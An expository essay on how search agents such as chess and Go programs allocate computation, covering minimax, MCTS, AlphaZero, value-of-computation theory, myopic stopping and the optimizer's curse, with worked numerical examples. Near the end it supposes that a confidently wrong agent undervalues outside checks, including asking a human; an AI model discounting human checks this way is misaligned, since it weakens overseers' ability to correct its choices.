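# What Search Agents' Uncertainty About Their Own Computations Reveals About Alignment Failures

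## How search agents choose, and what they can be uncertain about

A search agent, or planner, is a system that chooses an action by examining possible sequences of actions and comparing their estimated results. Chess and Go programs are the best-studied examples, and a car's route planner works the same way. Except in very small problems, a search agent has to act before it has examined every sequence. So besides comparing actions, it has to decide which calculations to carry out, how far to trust their results and when to stop. These decisions about its own calculations are sometimes wrong. The question is whether the errors are predictable, and whether their patterns reveal anything about AI systems that pursue the wrong thing.

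### Game trees and minimax

Two-player board games show most clearly how search agents choose. A game tree has the current position at its root, a branch for every legal move, a further branch for every reply, and so on until the game ends. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated how long it would take to examine the whole tree. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, which gives roughly $10^{120}$ lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

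A practical program therefore stops after a few moves and scores the positions where it stops, called "leaves", with an evaluation function, a rule that rates a position without examining what follows it. Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. Shannon offered the last two weights as rough estimates and warned that the formula is meaningless in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, for example, the formula puts White a queen ahead even though Black is about to recapture.

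Minimax turns leaf scores into a choice. In Shannon's illustration White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and White's moves turn out to be worth +1, −7 and −6. Here is a set of leaf scores that produces those values:

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +8 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

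Black picks the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White then picks the row with the highest minimum, which is A. The +8 under B is the highest score in the tree, but it doesn't affect White's choice because Black would never allow it. In a deeper tree, the two steps alternate from the leaves up to the root.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with six evaluations instead of nine. The program works through the table row by row. It evaluates all three replies in row A and finds that White can secure +1. The first reply in row B scores −7, so Black can hold B to −7 or less, and White will prefer A whatever the other two cells contain. The program therefore skips them. In row C, the first reply doesn't rule the move out but the second does, so the program skips the third. In a deeper tree, the program keeps two running bounds, alpha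 (the score the maximising player has already secured) and beta (the score the minimising player can already hold the other side to), and abandons a branch once beta is less than or equal to alpha.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program considers the moves. If it takes the rows in the order B, C, A, it has to evaluate all nine leaves. With 30 moves per position, looking three moves ahead for each side produces about 730 million leaves, of which alpha-beta has to evaluate only about 54,000 if the ordering is ideal. Chess programs therefore put a lot of effort into guessing the best move first, though a bad guess only slows the search.

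Alpha-beta is provably safe only in the sense that it returns a move as good as full minimax would return on the same leaf scores. It does not correct errors in those scores.

Strong chess programs also prune without proof. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists several such methods in Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Null-move pruning assumes that passing would be worse than any real move, so if a player would stand well enough even after a pass, the program drops the branch. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move does harm, so the program uses simple rules of thumb to recognise positions where zugzwang is unlikely. Futility pruning assumes a limit on how much the evaluation can change. Shannon had already proposed selecting moves for examination, and warned that the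 screening should not discard moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong. If this kind of pruning discards the best move, the final score does not show the error.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree through repeated simulations, without setting a fixed depth in advance, and directs more simulations to moves that look good so far. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) breaks each simulation into three steps.

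1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program picks one move at each level until it reaches a position it has not visited before, or the end of a game.
2. Evaluation. It estimates the value of that position and adds the position to the tree. The original method was the random playout: finish the game with random moves and see who wins. If the game is already over, the program uses the true result.
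3. Backing up. It passes the result back along the path. Every position on the path gains one visit, and its average score shifts to include the new result.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average or, in some versions, the move with the most visits.

The difficult step is selection. A program that always followed the best average would abandon a good move after one unlucky playout, while one that spread its simulations evenly would waste most of them. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a solution from the theory of slot machines, where a gambler must find the best machine while paying for every pull. Their method, UCT, selects in position $s$ the move $a$ that maximises

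$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move $a$ from position $s$, $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(s,a)$ is the number of those visits that went through $a$, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $c$ is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves that have been tried less often. It shrinks as a move is visited and grows slowly while other moves are visited instead. On the opponent's turns, the program reverses the sign of the results so that the search favors moves that are good for the side whose turn it is.

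Suppose a position has had 100 visits, a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and $c$ is 1:

| Move | Visits | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The next simulation goes to C, even though it has the worst average, because ten visits are weak evidence against it. If that simulation ends in a loss, C's average drops to 0.36 and its total to 1.01, which is still the highest, so C gets the next simulation too. After four straight losses, C's total is 0.86 and the next simulation goes to B. With $c$ at 0.2, the first of these simulations would have gone to A.

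For independent results between 0 and 1, Kocsis and Szepesvári start from a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$, where $t$ is the total number of trials and $s$ is the number on one option. The probability that the option's true average exceeds its observed average by that much is at most $t^{-4}$, or one in a hundred million at $t = 100$. The bonus is therefore an explicit and very generous margin for what the program has not yet worked out.

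Inside a tree, the results are not independent draws from a fixed source, because the selections lower down keep changing as the search learns. Kocsis and Szepesvári allow for this drift with a larger constant and prove that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as simulations accumulate. This is a long-run guarantee, and Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos that convergence can, in the worst case, take more than exponential time in the depth of the tree.

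### Policy networks and value networks

Random playouts are a crude way to score a position. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues describe, replaces them with a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy output (often called the policy network) gives each move a probability, $P(s,a)$, of being the one to play. The value output (the value network) gives a number $v$ between −1 and +1, an estimate of the expected result. The value output does the job of the playout, which is why *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the "Monte Carlo" in the method's name a misnomer. The policy output goes into the selection rule. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the program maximises

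$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is again the average result, $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to a move and the sum runs over all moves $b$ in the position. Go back to the three moves above, give them prior probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and set $c$ to 1.25. The totals become 0.70 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.46 for C. The simulation that UCT would have spent on C now goes to A, because the network rates C as unlikely.

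The network learns from the search it guides. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game, training adjusts $v$ towards the actual result and the policy output towards the distribution of visits from the search. This made it far more selective than earlier chess programs. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games.

Selectivity brings back a softer form of pruning by guesswork, in which no rule excludes a move but the program may never try it. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.001 and the budget is 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training. If results run from 0 to 1 and an untried move starts at 0, the bonus for that move stays below 0.04, so the program will not try it unless every other move looks nearly lost. In training, AlphaZero added random noise to the priors at the root, which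 gave such moves an occasional chance.

*Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025) notes that UCT loses its guarantee of converging on the best action when neural networks are added. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result given by the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which also learns its own model of how the game proceeds and uses the network's value inside its tree even for finished games. When MuZero searches more, it evaluates more imagined positions with the same network, and no real result corrects those evaluations during the search.

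The agent's choice also depends on how scores are combined up the tree. Minimax takes the highest or lowest score at each node, so a single badly overrated leaf can decide the choice at the root. Silver and colleagues argue that MCTS averages the network's errors over a subtree, where they tend to cancel. This is plausible for errors that differ from position to position, but averaging does not remove an error that every position in the subtree shares.

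### Computational uncertainty

Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, so, as Shannon pointed out, every position is already a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Two players of unlimited intellect would know the result before the first move, and an exact evaluation function would have only three values. A real program, however, scores positions on a continuous scale and may put White's chances at 65 per cent.

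Part of that 65 per cent is a forecast about fallible players, since a won position can be easy or very hard to win. The rest is computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that nobody has completed, even though the available information already determines the result. Two more familiar kinds of uncertainty have different sources. The outcome of a dice throw in backgammon is a matter of chance, and no amount of thought beforehand will settle it. A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards and has to see them to find out. Resolving computational uncertainty takes only calculation. A driver may face all three kinds at once: whether a lorry will break down on the motorway this afternoon, whether the bridge is closed today, and which of the thousand routes on the map in the glove box is shortest.

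The distinction is easy to miss in early MCTS because its playouts are random. Their results vary with the program's random numbers, but they estimate the position's value under best play, which is fixed.

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. One of its axioms requires logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. The statement "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" is mathematically equivalent to either a logical truth or a contradiction, so its probability must be 1 or 0, even for a person who has no idea which. The British statistician I. J. Good thought this was the wrong standard for anyone whose thinking takes time or effort. In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), he observed that it is sensible to bet on the 7 at a probability of 0.1, although the digit has only one possible value. He weakened the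 axiom so that two equivalent statements must have equal probabilities only once someone has seen that they are equivalent. A probability that obeys the weaker axiom can change through thought alone, without new outside evidence, and Good called it a dynamic probability.

A person who has done the calculation could take money from Good with certainty, but this does not show that Good was wrong to bet on the odds. Someone who has seen a poker opponent's cards can do the same to that opponent, and nobody concludes that the opponent was wrong to bet on the odds.

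Good's main application was chess. Analysis of a position hardly ever reaches checkmate, so it can seldom prove that a move wins. But it can replace a vague first impression of the probability of winning with a better-founded estimate, and Good saw this improvement as the purpose of analysis. This view also suggests a way to decide when further analysis is worth the effort, which Good went on to develop.

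If a planner's scores are probabilities of this kind, one can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the planner is right. A program is calibrated at 70 per cent if it wins about 70 per cent of the positions to which it gave a 70 per cent chance of winning. But calibration doesn't require any calculation. Someone who gives a probability of 0.1 to the digit being 7 at each of a thousand unexamined places in pi will be well calibrated, because about a hundred of those digits will be 7s. Good analysis has to move the probabilities towards 0 and 1 while keeping them calibrated.

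AlphaZero's training penalises the squared difference between $v$ and the actual result, and the average penalty is lowest when $v$ equals the average result. The value output should therefore be roughly calibrated on positions like those in AlphaZero's own games. Training does not push it to be calibrated on positions that its own play never produces.

### Three ways to choose badly

A planner's bad choice can come from three kinds of error. In a goal error, the objective is wrong. For example, a route planner for a restaurant's delivery drivers minimises fuel, but the restaurant wanted the food to arrive hot. In an evaluation error, the objective is right but the scores misrepresent it. The planner looks for the quickest route but estimates times from speed limits, so it gives a high score to a road that is jammed every evening at seven. In a computation error, the scores are sound but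 the planner has computed too little, or the wrong things. Its time estimates are accurate, but it compared only the routes that start on the main road, and the quickest one starts down a side street.

One way to tell these errors apart is to ask what would fix them. More search in the right place fixes a computation error. An evaluation error may remain after a great deal of search, until the search reaches true results or someone improves the scores. Neither more search nor better scores will fix a goal error, because a planner with perfect scores and unlimited time would just pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

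These distinctions are less clear in a working program. A deeper search or a better evaluation function can often prevent the same blunder, so it may count as a search error or an evaluation error depending on which fix an engineer has in mind. The goal can also be built into the scores. Shannon's formula has no separate term for checkmate; it gives the king a value of 200 points, more than everything else on the board combined. The rules of chess define winning independently, so anyone can check the formula against them. Many planners outside games have no such rules, and the scoring function may be the only written statement of what the designers wanted.

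An alignment failure usually means that a system competently pursues something its designers did not want. Goal errors fit this definition directly. A planner that misjudges a position or stops too early at first seems more incompetent than misdirected, but if its mistakes consistently lean in one direction, an observer who sees only its behaviour may find it hard to tell the difference. Whether such mistakes count as alignment failures is still an open question.

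## The value of a computation and the decision to stop

Thinking takes time, so a planner should keep thinking only while it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh the delay. I. J. Good and Matheson arrived at this idea separately in 1968. Good proposed it as a way to control search in chess, and later used the name "Type II rationality" for an agent that takes into account, in the best possible way, the time and effort its own thinking takes. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, started from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard had recently worked out how much a decision maker should pay for a piece of information. Matheson applied the same reasoning to information from a calculation. The analyst first sets up the main decision roughly, then compares several ways of analysing it in more detail and picks the most economic one.

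Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a working game program in the late 1980s. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they derived a formula for the expected value of a single search step, assuming that step would be the last. Their Othello program soundly beat an alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function, and it expanded significantly fewer nodes, so the gain came from choosing better which nodes to examine. They nonetheless called the last-step assumption "untenable in general" and set out a wider theory in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*.

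### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat thinking as a sequential decision problem in its own right. They call it "metalevel" because it sits one level above the choice of a move. It has four parts:

- **Belief states.** A state $s$ records the results of all the computations so far. Given those results, each option $i$ has an expected utility $\mu_i(s)$.
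- **Actions.** The agent can perform any available computation, such as one more simulation of a particular move, or it can stop.
- **Transitions.** A computation $E$ adds its result to the record and produces a new state $s'$. The agent doesn't know the result in advance, but its beliefs give each possible result a probability.
- **Rewards.** Each computation costs $c$. Stopping pays $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, the expected utility of the option that looks best at that point.

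Costs and utilities are on the same scale. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, $c = 0.01$ means the agent would give up one percentage point of its probability of winning to avoid one more simulation.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ if the agent makes the best possible choices from there on, including its choices about further computation. The value of computation (VOC) is

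$$\text{VOC}(E \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] - c - \max_i \mu_i(s)$$

The best policy is to perform the computation with the highest VOC and to stop when no computation has a positive one.

The trouble is that $V^*$ depends on every later decision about what to compute. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, deciding optimally what to compute is harder than solving the original problem. Practical programs therefore need an approximation, and the usual one is the myopic form:

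$$\text{VOC}_1(E \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(s')\right] - c - \max_i \mu_i(s)$$

This is the expected gain from performing $E$ and then acting at once, which is Russell and Wefald's last-step assumption again.

### Why the myopic rule stops too early

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. The first is known to give a reward of 0.7. The second gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts $c$ from its reward. After $s$ simulated successes and $f$ failures, the second option's expected reward is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, which is 1/2 before any simulations.

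One success would raise that expectation to 2/3, and one failure would lower it to 1/3. Both are below 0.7, so the agent would take the known option either way. The myopic VOC of the first simulation is therefore $-c$, and the myopic rule stops immediately, however small $c$ is.

Compare a plan that looks one step further: simulate once, stop after a failure, and simulate again after a success.

| Results | Probability | Expected payoff of unknown option | Choice | Gain over 0.7 |
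|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 1/3 | Known | 0 |
| Success, failure | 1/6 | 1/2 | Known | 0 |
| Success, success | 1/3 | 3/4 | Unknown | 0.05 |

The expected gain is 1/60 and the plan uses 1.5 simulations on average, so it is worthwhile whenever a simulation costs less than 1/90. A longer plan that takes a third simulation after two successes is worthwhile up to a cost of 3/220, or about 0.0136, per simulation. If the cost were close to zero, the agent could learn the frequency almost exactly and would earn about 0.745 on average, while the myopic agent would still earn 0.7.

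After one success, the myopic rule would run a second simulation, because that simulation has an expected gain of 1/30. But the rule stops before running any simulations, because the first has no value on its own.

Hay and colleagues prove that, given correct beliefs, the myopic rule never computes when it should stop, though it may pick the wrong computation. If the rule computes in some state, then one computation followed by stopping must be better than stopping now. The optimal policy does at least as well as that short plan, so it doesn't stop there either. As the example shows, the myopic rule can still stop too early. Hay and colleagues also show that if the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state that further computation could lead to, the optimal policy stops in the current state too.

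Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that the myopic rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. They also measured how much worse it does when this condition fails. In one test, an agent had to predict which of two outcomes was more likely and could first draw up to 29 noisy samples. The first sample improves the prediction, but a second cannot improve it on its own, because it either confirms the first or produces a tie. They trained a rule that combined the myopic value with the value of perfect information. Wherever the best policy took more than one sample, their rule did between 6.8 and 35.8 per cent better than the myopic one, and it was never more than 5.2 per cent below the optimum.

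That is a toy problem, but evidence that matters only in combination is also common in real decisions, especially when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off the evacuation, but two or more could be.

Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy is a partial remedy. For each option, it considers any number of further computations on that option alone. It solves the 0.7 example exactly, since only one option is unknown. In their test with 25 unknown options, it clearly beat the other rules. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty per sample fell, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice.

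### How long an optimal agent computes

An optimal agent doesn't think indefinitely. Hay and colleagues bound the expected number of computations $N$, starting from state $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\right)$$

Here $U_i$ is the true utility of option $i$, and the bracket is the value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent would do on average if it learned every true utility without having to compute. The optimal policy is at least as good as stopping at once, so the utility it loses by computing cannot, on average, exceed the utility it gains from choosing better. That gain cannot exceed the value of perfect information. In the 0.7 example, learning the frequency exactly would be worth 0.045. If each simulation uses up 0.01 of utility, an optimal agent therefore runs at most 4.5 simulations on average. For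 this kind of problem, Hay and colleagues also prove a limit that holds on every run, which is 18 simulations here.

Some problems have no such limit. Suppose one option has a known value of 1/2, and the other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the odds that the true frequency is 2/3 are $2^{s-f}$ to 1. These odds depend only on the difference, so a success followed by a failure leaves them unchanged. If each sample subtracts 0.005 from the agent's utility, the best policy is to keep sampling until successes or failures lead by two. Each pair of samples has a 4/9 chance of cancelling out (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, apparently by mistake). The agent stops after 3.6 samples on average and is certain to stop eventually, but no fixed number of samples is guaranteed to be enough.

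About one run in 660 lasts so long that the agent spends more on samples than perfect information was worth at the start. Continuing is still reasonable, because what it spent on earlier samples can't be recovered and the next pair is worth exactly as much as the first pair was. A long deliberation is therefore weak evidence of a bad stopping rule.

### Why one score per option is not enough

Hay and colleagues show by counterexample that when an agent is choosing computations, there may be no optimal rule that scores each option on its own record and always examines the one with the highest score. John Gittins proved that such a rule does exist for bandit problems, the mathematical version of a gambler choosing among slot machines, when the machines are independent and future winnings are discounted at a constant rate.

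In their example, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities. The agent can learn either value exactly at a cost of 0.2. There is also a third option of known value. These are the expected results, net of costs, if the agent continues optimally after the first check:

| Value of known option | Stop now | Check A first | Check B first |
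|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

A and B are the same in both rows, but the better first check changes from A to B. If B turns out to be bad, the agent has no good alternative when the known option is worth 0, but it can fall back on that option when it is worth 1, which makes checking B more useful. A score that depends only on an option's own record cannot produce this reversal.

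### Simulations are not real moves

UCT's selection formula comes from bandit theory, which is a deeper problem than the choice of score. A gambler wins or loses money on every pull, whereas a game program's simulations matter only through the move it finally plays. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, describe this difference in terms of regret, the gap between the best option's value and the value of the option chosen. Bandit rules keep the cumulative regret of all the pulls low, but a planner should minimize simple regret, which is the regret of the final choice alone. They cite a result by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz that, in many cases, the lower the cumulative regret, the higher the simple regret.

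As a result, UCT simulates low-rated moves too rarely. It avoids simulations that are likely to lose, as a gambler should, even though a simulated loss does no harm and might show that the move is better than it looks. Bandit theory also provides no stopping rule, because it assumes that the gambler keeps playing.

In the earlier UCT example, move A had an average of 0.60 after 60 visits, B had 0.50 after 30, and C had 0.40 after 10. No single simulation can change which move has the best average, since B would need eight straight wins to overtake A and C would need six. If the program ranks moves by their averages, every simulation has a myopic value of zero, even before accounting for the time it takes. The myopic rule therefore stops, while UCT continues until its budget runs out. Neither method calculates whether a batch of ten simulations on C would be worth the time.

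Tolpin and Shimony suggest changing only the first step of each simulation. At the root, the program either spends half its simulations on the current best move and the rest on the others, or uses a version of UCT's formula in which the exploration bonus grows faster. Deeper in the tree it keeps UCT, because the aim there is to estimate a position's value accurately. In most of their tests, which included random trees and a sailing problem, this gave lower simple regret than plain UCT.

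Theoretical bounds are an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. The best known bounds on simple regret are better for even sampling than for UCB, the bandit rule behind UCT, but UCB appears to do better in practice.

Hay and colleagues tested their version in Go on a 9×9 board. They changed how the UCT engine of Pachi, a strong Go program, chose the first move of each simulation. The new rule used an upper bound on the value of further samples, stopped when that bound fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. The standard engine kept its own stopping rule and could also save simulations for later. At 10,000 simulations a move, the modified engine won 64 per cent of 1,000 games against the standard one.

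The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets. With very few simulations, stopping early leads to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations add little to later moves. The experiment changed both the selection rule and the stopping rule, so the 64 per cent cannot be credited to either alone. Stopping probably accounts for a good part of it, since Huang, Coulom and Lin found in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* that how a program divides its time among moves can have a very significant effect on its strength on the full 19×19 board.

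A program can also learn what to compute. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay started from UCT and used reinforcement learning to improve the rule that selects simulations. In the board game Hex, the learned rules outperformed UCT when the number of computations was small. This fits the theory that UCT converges on the best move given enough simulations, since a poor allocation should then do the most damage when there are few.

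### Static and dynamic values

So far each option has had a single unknown payoff. In a real search tree, the agent will make further choices after its first move, and it may be able to think again before making them. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, show why this matters with an example of two rooms. One room has two boxes and the other has five, each holding an unknown amount of money. The agent chooses a room and then takes one box. The rooms are equally good if it has to choose a box blindly, but if it can look inside the boxes after entering, it should choose the room with five.

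Suppose each box holds between £0 and £100, with all amounts equally likely. Without looking, either room is worth £50. With looking, the room with two boxes is worth about £67 and the room with five about £83. Sezener and Dayan call the first figure the static value and the second the dynamic value. If $Z_j$ is the uncertain value of the $j$-th outcome that a move makes available, and chance plays no part in what follows, then

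$$\text{static} = \max_j \mathbb{E}[Z_j], \qquad \text{dynamic} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_j Z_j\right]$$

The static value is the move's expected value if the agent does no more thinking, and the dynamic value is its expected value if the agent resolves all its remaining uncertainty. If the agent plans a limited amount of further computation, the move's expected value lies between the two.

This analysis shows a flaw in a common formula for the VOC, which assigns value to a computation only if it might change the first move. Suppose the agent already prefers the room with five boxes and can look into one of them now. It will still choose that room whatever it finds, so the common formula, applied to static values, gives the look a value of zero. But the look helps the agent choose a box, which raises its expected winnings by £12.50. Sezener and Dayan's definition counts that gain. They prove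 that a program that uses the common formula with static values to pick computations one at a time can fail to find the best move, even with unlimited computation. Their own definition avoids this failure under certain assumptions.

The effect of the new definition depends on the assumptions about beliefs and outcomes. Their implementation uses normally distributed beliefs, so a single sample could, in principle, always be extreme enough to change the agent's decision. In the 0.7 example, each simulation can only succeed or fail, so a rule that adds one simulation at a time would stop immediately even with the new definition.

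In tests on random trees, the static version did best when related outcomes had related values, partly because, unlike its competitors, it could use those relations. When the values were unrelated, it tied with a Bayesian variant of UCT. In a small version of peg solitaire, the static version was best at low budgets, while the dynamic version was among the best at high ones. Both versions take a lot of calculation, so Sezener and Dayan recommend them mainly where each simulation also takes a lot of computation.

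### Information that does not change the decision

Programs often choose their next computation by where their uncertainty is greatest. In *Search as Computation Allocation* (2027, first released in July 2026), Tuisov proves that this can go arbitrarily wrong, even when the program measures only information about which decision is best.

For example, suppose a decision depends on two unknown facts, and the agent can look up only one. The first is the result of a fair coin toss, and the agent loses 0.002 if it guesses wrong. The second is true with probability 0.1, and the agent loses 1 if it guesses wrong. Looking up the coin toss provides more information, 1 bit against 0.47, so an agent that maximises information gain would choose it. This reduces the expected loss by 0.001, whereas looking up the other fact would reduce it by 0.1, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit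 as the loss for guessing the coin toss wrong approaches zero.

A chess program faces the same problem when two moves are almost equally good. It may be very uncertain which is better, but picking the worse one would make little difference.

Information gain does equal the myopic value of a computation when the agent's task is to state probabilities and it is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Choosing a move is not that kind of task. What survives is a one-sided bound. If the largest possible loss is $L_{\max}$ and depends only on the quantity that the agent is learning about, then

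$$\text{VOC}_1 \le L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2}$$

where $I$ is the expected information gain, measured with natural logarithms, and $\text{VOC}_1$ is taken before subtracting costs. A computation with an expected gain of 0.02 units cannot reduce the expected loss by more than a tenth of the maximum. So a program can safely skip a computation if it is sure that the computation will provide very little information, but it has no guarantee that an informative one is worth doing.

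Tuisov also shows which approximations lead from the VOC to UCT. The program first replaces the effect of a simulation on the final move with its effect on the choice at each node along the way. It then replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value. With these approximations, the calculation takes little compute, but it ignores how much the moves at the root differ in value and how likely a change deep in the tree is to alter the final choice.

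A\*, a standard route-planning method, repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance travelled so far, $g$, and estimated distance remaining, $h$. A common variant uses $g + wh$, where $w$ is a weight. Under several simplifying assumptions, Tuisov similarly derives this order from the myopic VOC, with the weight expressing a belief about how $h$ relates to the true remaining distance. So even a simple search order can contain a hidden assumption about the accuracy of the evaluation function, and if that assumption is wrong, the planner will examine the wrong routes.

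### When the agent is confidently wrong

Every quantity in the VOC formula comes from the agent's own beliefs about how good each option is, what a computation might find and how much the result would change the choice. As Callaway and colleagues note, the payoff the agent expects when it stops matches the real average payoff if its model is unbiased. The optimality results above depend on the same condition.

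Suppose the agent again has a known option worth 0.7, but now believes that the other option succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, as firmly as if it had already seen 89 successes in 98 simulations. The true frequency is 40 per cent. The agent considers a frequency below 0.7 almost impossible, so it values perfect information at less than 0.00001. Each simulation would reduce its payoff by 0.001, so it runs none and takes an option worth 0.4 instead of one worth 0.7. If someone had made it run simulations anyway, about 67 would typically have changed its mind. They would have reduced its payoff by 0.067, but switching to the known option would have raised it by 0.3.

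A better stopping rule doesn't help here, because even the optimal policy computed from these beliefs stops at once, as the bound on expected computation requires. Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence because it prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. An underconfident agent wastes some simulations, but their results then correct its beliefs.

More computation can also create false confidence. Hay and colleagues treat simulations as independent samples of an option's true value. But if one network scores every simulation and misjudges a whole family of positions, its errors are not independent. A program that assumes they are will become more certain with each simulation without becoming more accurate.

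Most game programs don't calculate a VOC, but their selection rules serve the same purpose. When AlphaZero's policy network gives a move a very low probability, the effect is much the same as estimating a low VOC for examining it. The theory therefore suggests what kinds of mistakes to expect from search agents in practice.

Programs should tend to miss moves that pay off only after several accurate follow-ups, when the score doesn't improve along the way. They should have little trouble with a sacrifice that wins material back on the next move, but one that needs six quiet moves before it pays off is like the unknown option in the 0.7 example, where no single step of analysis looks worthwhile. When a program misses such a move, its search record should contain few visits to it. If the evaluation function is sound, forcing the program to examine the move should correct the choice.

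An agent that has simply run out of time should make most of its mistakes in positions where its scores for the best moves are close, and a larger budget should remove many of them. An agent that is confidently wrong can make serious mistakes even when those scores are far apart, probably most often in positions unlike those it trained on. Extra time should help it less, because it will spend most of that time on the moves it already prefers. It should also undervalue outside checks, including asking a human, because it expects the answer to agree with its own.

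## Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

An agent can be overconfident even when its scores are right on average, because it acts on the highest score. An option may get the highest score because it is good or because the evaluation function overrates it, and usually it's a bit of both. The chosen option therefore tends to be worth less than its score, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

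The proof is short. Let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and estimate $V_i$, and suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible errors equals $\mu_i$. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_j] = \mu_j \ge \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The first step holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, and the last because no option is worth more than the best one. The first and last quantities are equal only if the best option always gets the highest estimate. The argument does not require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

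If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then decide the choice less often. It averages 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1 and 0.07 when they differ by 3, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, the 2006 paper that named the effect. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.

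### A hundred options

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the top estimate averages about 3.55. Only half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between options, so the top option's true value averages half its estimate, about 1.77.

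Bayes' rule gives the correction. With true values of spread $\sigma_\mu$ around 0 and errors of spread $\sigma_\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V_i] = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,V_i$$

Here the fraction is 1/2. An agent that halves every estimate expects 1.77 and gets 1.77. But suppose the errors really have a spread of 2 and the agent still halves:

| Real error spread | Top estimate | Agent expects | Agent gets |
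|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 2.80 | 1.12 |

With the noisier evaluation function, the agent expects a higher value from the option it picks but gets a lower one. It should have divided its estimate of that value by five. How well this correction works depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own error.

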